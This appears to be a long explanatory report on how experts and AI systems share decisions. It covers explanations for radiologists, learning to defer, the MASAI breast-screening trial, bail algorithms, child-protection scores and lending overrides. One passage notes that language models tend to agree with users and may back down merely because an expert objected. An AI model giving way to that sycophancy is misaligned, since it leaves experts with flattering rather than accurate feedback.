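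The researchers also tried giving arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The second argument gave them a reason to doubt the AI's answer, but they could not necessarily find the right one.

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations of its chosen answer raised people's accuracy by 5%. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so they may have learned from the AI's obvious mistakes to rely on it less.

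These participants were not experts, but explanations have also failed to help in other settings. *Are model explanations useful in practice* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports that they did not help people detect fraud or match research papers to reviewers, and the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no difference on average.

### Reasons that start an argument

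Experts may also treat an explanation as a claim they can dispute. In a field experiment in Portugal from October 2019 to June 2020, job counsellors assessed whether newly unemployed people were likely to stay out of work for a year or more. A model rated each person's risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellors could change the rating. At three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and the risk score. At three others, 79 counsellors also saw the six factors that contributed most to the rating.

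*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) found that the factors made counsellors slightly more confident but barely affected the quality of their decisions.

The effect was larger in some cases than the overall result suggests. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high-risk. The model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, but counsellors tended to believe the opposite. Counsellors who saw the six factors were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who didn't when college education was not among the factors, and about 14 points less accurate when it was. Most of the additional loss of accuracy came from cases where counsellors changed the model's rating.

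A list of factors shows which inputs affected the model's score, but people can easily mistake it for a list of causes. A counsellor can confirm that someone has a degree, but this doesn't show whether that person will find work. It only prompts the counsellor to apply a general belief about graduates, which in this experiment was a worse guide than the model. In another setting, the expert's belief might reflect information the model lacks, and the expert's disagreement with the model could be useful.

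Agreement with the factors can mislead counsellors in the opposite direction. Using the same experiment, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, found that counsellors' relative confidence rose when the explanation listed factors they already considered important. Neither reaction shows whether the prediction is right for the person being counselled.

The experiment assigned whole job centres to each condition, and there were only six centres, so differences between them may explain part of these results. The counsellors also never learned whether their assessments had been accurate, so they could not discover that their belief about graduates was causing errors.

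### Three formats for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 output on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

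| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly different from zero. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that radiologists could follow the reasoning, compare it with what they knew and reject it when it was flawed.

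Their detailed results support this only in part. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists who saw that reasoning also received better advice. In the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The radiologists who saw it were 94% accurate, against 96% with the list and 90% with the single diagnosis. But this comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could matter most, and an analysis that included all the cases and adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

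The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with their explanation. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no reasons. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 91% of cases if the step-by-step reasoning was correct and in 94% if it contained errors. Radiologists who were checking the reasoning closely should have followed the diagnosis less often when the reasoning contained errors.

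The evidence against the ranked list is clearer. Radiologists who saw it usually accepted its first diagnosis, even when it was wrong. Doctors routinely list alternatives to avoid settling on one too early, so this effect was unintended. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options can look complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

### What experts can check

An explanation is most useful when it makes an answer easier to check than to find. If an AI marks a possible hairline fracture that a radiologist overlooked, the radiologist can look at that spot and see whether the bone is broken. If the explanation for a loan prediction is that the applicant missed two payments last spring, a loan officer can check the file, but this confirms only the input. No explanation can show on the day of the decision whether the applicant will repay.

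In Everett and colleagues' study, the AI wrote that a patient had a fever, but the case gave a temperature of 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. A clinician objected, and the AI accepted the correction. The clinician could catch the error because the AI had made a specific written claim that could be checked against the case notes.

Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An error in the explanation is a good reason to re-examine the diagnosis, but finding no error shows only that the stated argument is coherent.

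### Questioning the AI

Riedl and Weidmann's participants gained a great deal from being able to question the AI, but the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial gained almost nothing from GPT-4, even though they could also converse with it. Both groups in Everett and colleagues' trial could converse with the AI, so that trial doesn't isolate the effect of conversation either.

Experts also don't always use the option. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 11% of the clinicians who saw the AI first and 33% of those who judged first typed nothing beyond the required case and answers. All of those in the second group who typed nothing more still changed at least one answer after reading the AI's analysis, using it as a written second opinion.

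Language models tend to agree with the user, so an AI may back down because the expert is right or merely because the expert objected. The temperature in the notes, not the AI's apology, showed that it was right to back down about the fever. An expert can get a more informative reply by asking what evidence would distinguish two diagnoses than by asking whether the AI agrees with theirs.

### Why user ratings are a poor guide

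An organization may choose badly among these designs if it relies on which one its staff prefer. Buçinca and colleagues found that people tended to perform worse with the systems they trusted and liked more. On the beer reviews, 70% of Bansal and colleagues' participants found the AI useful when it came with explanations written by a person and adapted to its confidence, compared with 57% when it showed only a confidence score, but their accuracy was not significantly better. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, although their performance differed between formats.

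In the study by Everett and colleagues, 96% to 97% of clinicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. An organization can learn more by testing each design on past cases with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong, and counting how often its own experts follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong.

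## Splitting cases between the AI and the expert

An organization can change which cases its experts see, as well as what information they see about each one. Under selective automation, the AI decides some cases alone and experts decide the rest. This saves time, and it can also make decisions more accurate if experts get the cases where their judgement helps most.

In a simple version of this split, the AI gives every case a probability. Software automatically decides the cases with probabilities above an upper threshold or below a lower one. It sends the rest to a person, who may or may not see the AI's probability.

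Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications. It automatically approves the 600 with a predicted default risk below 4%, declines the 150 with a risk above 30%, and sends the other 250 to its loan officers. If the officers see the score, those 250 are collaborative decisions. If they don't, the AI alone decides 750 cases and the officers alone decide 250, so nobody has to combine two views of the same applicant.

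### Learning to defer

Whether the AI should pass a case to an expert depends on how likely the expert is to be right, as well as on the AI's confidence. An AI that is only 65% sure of a diagnosis does not need help from a doctor who would be right only 55% of the time.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which a model learns both what to predict and when to leave the decision to a person. The paper gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the kind without pigment. If the model deferred whenever it was unsure, it would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting this kind, the model should decide these cases itself.

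Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as minimizing

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*X*) ≠ *Y*} × 1{*r*(*X*) = 0} + 1{*M* ≠ *Y*} × 1{*r*(*X*) = 1} ]

- *X* is what the AI knows about the case, and *Y* is the right answer.
- *h*(*X*) is the AI's answer, and *M* is the expert's.
- *r*(*X*) is 0 if the AI decides the case and 1 if the expert does.
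- 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it isn't.
- E is the average over all cases.

The first term counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases they receive. *L* is therefore the share of all cases that the whole arrangement gets wrong. To make it as small as possible, the system should send a case to the expert when

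max Pr(*Y* = *y* | *X*) ≤ Pr(*M* = *Y* | *X*)

The left side is the chance that the AI's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right on a case like this one. If the expert were equally accurate on every case, the right side would be constant, and the AI's confidence alone would be enough to divide the cases.

Mozannar and Sontag show that a model too simple to learn every kind of case can do better if it learns what to predict and when to defer at the same time. The alternative is to train the model as usual, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Suppose that most scans are of a kind that the expert reads perfectly but the model can't learn. A model trained on all the scans will be fitted to these as well, and may do badly on the others as a result. Learning both together allows the training to focus on the cases that the model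 will keep. This requires a record of the expert's past decisions alongside the right answers.

Researchers have since extended the method to several experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) summarizes that work. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the method to experts who vary over time.

### People change when their cases change

Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". Mozannar and Sontag also assume that an expert's answer to a case doesn't depend on which other cases the system sends them, so a radiologist who reads only the scans that are difficult for the AI would judge each one exactly as they would in an ordinary mix of scans.

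People may not behave this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, point out that both people's expectations and their effort can change with the cases they receive. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the experiment with 227 radiologists.)

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with fact-checking. Suppose that 65% of a set of statements are true, and that the AI automatically accepts any statement it considers more than 58% likely to be true. People check the rest without seeing the AI's probability. If they know how the system works, they will expect a larger share of false statements than before and judge accordingly. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people would get 65.3% of these statements right. A method that treats people's behaviour as fixed predicts only 61.2%, so it would underestimate what they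 can contribute.

### Comparing people with the AI at each probability

Agarwal and colleagues divide the cases using a function, *V*(*x*). Here *x* is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) is the chance that a person who sees *x* classifies the statement correctly.

An AI working alone calls the statement true if *x* is above 50% and false if it is below. It is therefore right with a probability equal to the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The rule is to automate a case when

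*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

and otherwise to give it to a person along with the AI's probability. With illustrative numbers, the rule works like this:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | AI |
| 55% | 55% | 65% | Person |

With 100 statements of each kind, the AI alone would get 145 of the 200 right, people alone would get 147, and dividing the statements between them would get 155. The AI and the people are almost equally accurate overall, but they do well on different cases.

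Automation makes decisions more accurate only when people make poor use of the AI's predicted probabilities. If people used them perfectly, automation would only save time.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system produced it. People who see 70% must be equally accurate whether the AI gave that statement 70% or the figure is an average over statements it gave 50% and 90%. If this holds, researchers can measure *V*(*x*) once, by showing people the AI's exact probabilities, and then predict how well many other arrangements would work.

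Whether to show people the AI's exact probability also depends on the shape of *V*(*x*). People may make less effort when the AI seems sure, and if their effort drops enough, a vaguer figure could lead to better decisions. The exact figure is best if *V* is convex, meaning that people do at least as well on average when they see a different probability for each of two cases as when they see the average of the two probabilities for both.

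### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in two stages with US adults, whose pay depended partly on their accuracy. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true and could search the web. The AI, GPT-4o, had no web access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities and explained to participants what calibration meant.

In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements, and for each one they saw the AI's probability that it was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o alone. But when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. When it was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than guessing. People also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than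 on those it put at 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design five policies and predict their outcomes. In September 2024, they tested all five policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy. The accuracy figures below include the AI's automatic decisions.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
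| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest | Only the share of true statements among those they receive (57%) | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case | AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case | Only the overall share of true statements (65%) | 67.3% | 68.9% |

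Automating the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with showing people the AI's probability for every statement. A probability near 50% gives people little help, and once the AI was deciding the confident cases, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The second policy therefore came close to the usual goal of complementarity. It did better than either people or the AI alone, even though people saw no AI prediction for any individual statement. The experiment with 227 radiologists led to a similar conclusion, that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help.

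Dividing the cases also saved time. Averaged over all the statements, people spent 55% less time under the first policy and 64% less under the second than when they judged every statement with the AI's probability.

The AI's predictions are much more useful to people when people have to make every decision. In that case, showing them the exact probability raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and the three-level version did just as well.

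Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a statistical model combining each person's own probability with the AI's as well as possible would get 75.3% right, barely more than the first policy. A more elaborate way of combining the two would therefore have added little.

People did worse than the AI on the cases where it was confident mainly because they were overconfident themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that accuracy would have risen by 1.7 points if people had not been overconfident in their own information, but by only 0.1 if they had given the AI enough weight. The radiologists' main error, by contrast, was giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice.

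The predictions were good, but people who saw only the overall share of true statements did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people. The method may be less reliable when an expert and an AI examine the same evidence. In this experiment, the correlation between people's own estimates and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20, after controlling for whether the statement was true. A radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray would probably agree more closely, and their shared evidence could make *V*(*x*) change from one policy to another.

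### The same task with a stronger model

Once researchers have measured *V*(*x*), they can estimate the effect of a better AI without recruiting more people. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. With web access, Sol alone got 86.4% right. If people had made every decision after seeing Sol's prediction, they would have got an estimated 83.0% right.

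With Sol, the best policy would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% with GPT-4o. But people would raise overall accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o, because they would do only slightly better than Sol on most of these statements.

These estimates assume that people respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The researchers also checked 20 of the statements that Sol had apparently got wrong and found that the database's answer was incorrect or ambiguous for 12 of them. Sol is therefore probably more accurate than 86.4%, and the small gain from adding people is uncertain.

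### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden divided cases more cautiously. In standard Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported screening.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI therefore never cleared a woman without a radiologist also reading her mammogram.

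This assigns the second reader to the exams that contain most of the cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an early safety analysis of the trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite studies of the same software in which 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening had a score of 10.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the reading and detection figures. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results.

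| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared.

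The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers there without significantly more false alarms. The software failed to process 342 mammograms, so these went through standard reading.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the existing one by more than a margin researchers set in advance. The margin was 20% more interval cancers. Lång and colleagues say they chose it by considering interval cancers together with the amount of reading, since a health service might accept slightly more interval cancers in return for much less reading.

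The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Even the top of that range, 18% more interval cancers, is within the 20% margin, so AI-supported screening passed the test. But the range also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The subtitle of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", accurately describes the counts of 82 and 93, but chance could easily explain the difference.

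The trial also can't show how much of the result came from dividing the cases, because radiologists in the AI group could see the risk scores. For mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were supposed to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves. They also had instructions to call back nearly all women in the highest 1% of risk.

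The workload fell because most mammograms went to one reader instead of two. Radiologists may have found more cancers because of the marks, the scores or the instructions. To separate these effects, a trial would need another group in which the AI chose the number of readers but the radiologists saw none of its output.

According to Lång and colleagues, only the radiologists with more than two years of experience in breast imaging could read mammograms alone, so a clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same results.

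Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection has also been higher with AI outside Sweden. In Denmark, the rate was 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI and 7.0 without it, and in Germany it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences may explain part of these gains.

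### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should have more clearly separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their proposal. In their view, radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so they may ignore good advice or rely on bad advice. They propose three models:

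- **AI first.** The AI does the early work, such as preparing the patient's history from medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could use different arrangements at different times. For example, a trauma centre might have the AI review chest X-rays first overnight, but have the doctor review them first when teaching trainees.

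The fact-checking experiment supports case allocation, although its participants were not experts. The other two models divide the work within a case, so the expert still has to decide when to trust the AI. For example, a radiologist who starts from an AI summary of a patient's history has to consider whether it left out something important. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes.

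The work within a single case can also be divided. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split the review of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. A language model scored every aspect, and a selection rule determined which ones also needed a human score. Human scores are most useful for aspects that strongly affect the final rating and remain uncertain given the AI's scores.

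This method predicted the final review scores of roughly 3,400 conference papers about as well as a full set of human assessments did, using 20% to 30% of the human input. But because it was trying to predict reviewers' conclusions, it could reproduce their mistakes about which papers were good.

### What an organization gives up

In selective automation, people don't review the cases where the AI is most confident, and those cases may include some of its worst errors. In the bank example, if the 600 automatically approved applicants have an average default risk of 2%, about 12 will default without a loan officer ever having seen their files. The bank may accept this as a normal cost of lending, but a hospital might not accept the same error rate for a fatal disease.

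Calibration doesn't protect against a sudden change. A model can be right in 98% of its confident cases for years and then do badly on scans from a new machine, while its confidence scores stay just as high. Agarwal and colleagues note that an organization can recalibrate an AI as conditions slowly change, but only if it learns the right answers.

In the breast screening studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists found had a score of 10. A system that automatically cleared every mammogram with a score of 1 to 9 would have missed the other 10% to 13%. MASAI kept one radiologist for these mammograms, so it provides no evidence that removing that radiologist would be safe.

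People are also left with harder cases. In the fact-checking experiment, people who received only the uncertain statements got about 64% of them right, compared with 69% when they judged every statement without the AI's predictions. A manager who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that people's skills had declined.

A full day of difficult cases could also be more tiring than a mix of easy and difficult ones, but an experiment with eight statements per policy can't measure that. MASAI counted readings rather than minutes, so 44% fewer readings does not necessarily mean that radiologists spent 44% less time.

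Finally, if nobody reviews the cases the AI is confident about, the organization may not notice that the AI has started getting them wrong. The organization also stops learning how well people would do on those cases, so it can't tell whether its thresholds are still right. But human review may have been a weaker check than it seemed. When researchers reduced the reliability of an AI that analyzes heart sounds, most physicians did not report that it had got worse.

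An organization can keep a partial check on the AI by sending people a random sample of its confident cases, preferably without showing them the AI's answers. If the AI's error rate in these cases rises from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors in a sample of 500 rises from 10 to 20. Rare failures are much harder to find. If 1 confident case in 1,000 has a dangerous error, a sample of 500 has only about a 39% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 3,000. The reviewer would still have to recognize the error.

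## What happens when experts may override the prediction

An expert with the final say improves on the AI only if their overrides are right often enough. Campagner and colleagues could count the correct overrides in their medical studies because every case had a known diagnosis. Courts and businesses often can't do this, because the decision can determine whether anyone learns the right answer.

### The selective labels problem

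At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant can go free until trial. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later learns whether they missed a hearing or committed a new offence. If the judge jails them, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or "label". Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they reject.

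Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants and the judge jails 20 of them. The court's records can't show whether those 20 were dangerous, so we can't tell from the records whether the judge was right to override the algorithm.

One solution relies on courts that assign cases to judges roughly at random, so each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 9 offend, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 7 offend. Researchers can have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known. If 4 of those 10 offended, jailing them would have left 80 people free, of whom 5 offended. The algorithm would then have done better than the strict judge at choosing the additional people to jail. This comparison is fair only if the two judges are about equally good at choosing the first 10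 to jail. It also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

Another solution is to show judges the algorithm's output in a random selection of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that this reveals the change in the number of mistakes, even though the total stays unknown. The proof relies on the fact that, with random selection, the share of defendants who would behave well if released is the same with and without the score. For example:

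| Per 100 defendants | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 60 | 63 |
| Released and offended | 15 | 12 |
| Jailed but would have behaved well | Unknown | 3 fewer |
| Jailed and would have offended | Unknown | 3 more |

With the score, the judge releases 3 more people who behave well, so there must be 3 fewer such people in jail. The judge also releases 3 fewer people who offend. That makes 6 fewer mistakes per 100 cases. If jailing someone needlessly is ℓ times as bad as releasing someone who offends, then

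change in expected loss = change in share released who offend − ℓ × change in share released who behave well

The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This requirement could fail if a judge told a defendant about the score, since that might change how the defendant behaved. The method also requires that what a judge sees in one case not influence their decisions in others.

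Evaluating the AI alone is harder, because the AI decides no cases in such a trial. If the AI would have released someone the judge did not, what that person would have done is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore use the known outcomes to calculate the best and worst results the AI alone could have had.

### Judges and bail

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between lenient and strict judges to evaluate an algorithm on bail decisions in New York City. In their simulation, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. In the 2017 working paper, they also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges often responded to "noise" as if it were a sign of risk.

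The judges never saw this algorithm's predictions, so the simulation can't show how well they would have used them. Judges may also have goals besides reducing total crime, such as preventing violence in particular or treating racial groups alike.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025; first released in 2023) examines bail decisions in a US city where judges received algorithmic recommendations. The decisions date from October 2016 onwards, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

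An average across all the judges would have hidden this minority. In the 2023 version, Angelova and colleagues offer some evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to striking events.

The randomized trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail, which defendants must pay to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

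Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial's interim data. The PSA's recommendation was available for every case, but the judge saw it in only about half.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
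| PSA chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from about 70% to 75%, but did not change the share of the judge's decisions that were wrong. The PSA alone would have had a significantly higher error rate than the judge for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. The researchers also tested a language model in the judge's place, and it did worse than the judge too, but they ran that test no later than October 2024 and models have improved greatly since.

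These results may not contradict those from New York, because the two comparisons differ. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges who jailed the same share of defendants. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The scores may therefore rank defendants reasonably well even though the formula's threshold is too strict, and a court could change that threshold without changing the scores.

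The analysis also defines a correct decision narrowly. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended if released on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended after paying bail. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study differed so much that results from one judge can't establish how well others would use the same scores.

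### Child protection workers and faulty scores

Child protection hotline workers decide which reports need an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers using a risk-scoring tool that sometimes displayed the wrong score. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

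The experts had heard the caller's allegation themselves, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family's situation. However, detecting a wrong score is only part of making a good decision, and even the corrected score only predicted risk.

Grimon and Mills (revised February 2026) ran a randomized trial to test whether a risk-prediction tool protects children. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers reviewed each report. For a random half of the families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

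The score summarized the family's history with the agency but did not use the new allegation. The tool did not recommend whether to investigate, and the workers could ignore the score. They noted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers measured harm to children using statewide hospital records. These covered children whether or not the agency had investigated their families, so the decision to investigate did not affect whose outcomes were known. The researchers combined six kinds of hospital visit, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs, into one index.

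When experts had access to the score, the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a barely statistically significant result (*p* = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, though the evidence for this drop is weaker (*p* = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%. This result is statistically stronger, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

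The workers achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by investigating more families or more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6% when the teams didn't. Children whose families the teams chose not to investigate also had somewhat less later harm when the teams had the score.

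Notes from the workers' discussions suggest how a score could help people who did not simply follow it. Teams that had the score more often mentioned who had custody, the other children in the home and how the current situation compared with the past. Almost all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in the notes. The score may have saved workers from searching through old records and left them more time to think about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have had some of the same effect, by reminding workers to consider the family's history.

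A child with a high score also may not need another investigation. In the previous year, the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. Workers have to judge how much a visit would help, and the score only predicts how much danger a child is in.

Grimon and Mills then estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm, for example that children whom only the workers had chosen to investigate would have been no worse off without a visit. The workers with the score still did slightly better under realistic assumptions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore much better evidence of augmentation than of complementarity. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that an algorithm with richer data might do better.

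Hospital records miss both neglect that never leads to a hospital visit and the distress an investigation can cause a family. The score also had no clear effect on how often people reported the same children again or how many went into foster care, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in foster care.

### Hiring, stocking and lending

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service jobs at different times in different locations. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers could override the test's recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to do so more often hired workers who left sooner.

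Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken, and not only because they had information the test lacked. But the firms did not decide at random which managers made more exceptions, and these managers' hires may have left sooner because the managers were harder to work for. How long workers stay is also a narrow measure, since a manager may knowingly choose someone who will serve customers better but leave sooner.

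In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested what happened when merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.8% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing.

A merchant's own knowledge is more valuable for a new product, because the tool has little sales history for it. For an old product, the history already reflects much of what the merchant knows. The retailer could therefore let merchants override the tool only for newer products.

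Recent studies of lending also suggest that people add the most when they have information the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that lends to small businesses. According to the presentation *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the company used only human judgement from 2016 to 2020 and only AI from 2021 to mid-2023. It then had loan officers decide using AI recommendations, partly because it wanted to reach clients for whom soft information (facts that are hard to record as data, such as an owner's reputation) might matter more.

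Loan officers raised profits further above what the AI's recommendations would have earned when they collected and used more soft information. They raised profits less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The study covers only loans the company approved in 2024, so it can't show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

The online lender LendingClub randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which allows a person to review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions*, a 2026 paper, reports that reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles on record. The reviewers' changes also predicted defaults that the AI had missed. The paper attributes this result to reviewers detecting hidden risk, although a higher rate can itself cause defaults by raising a borrower's payments.

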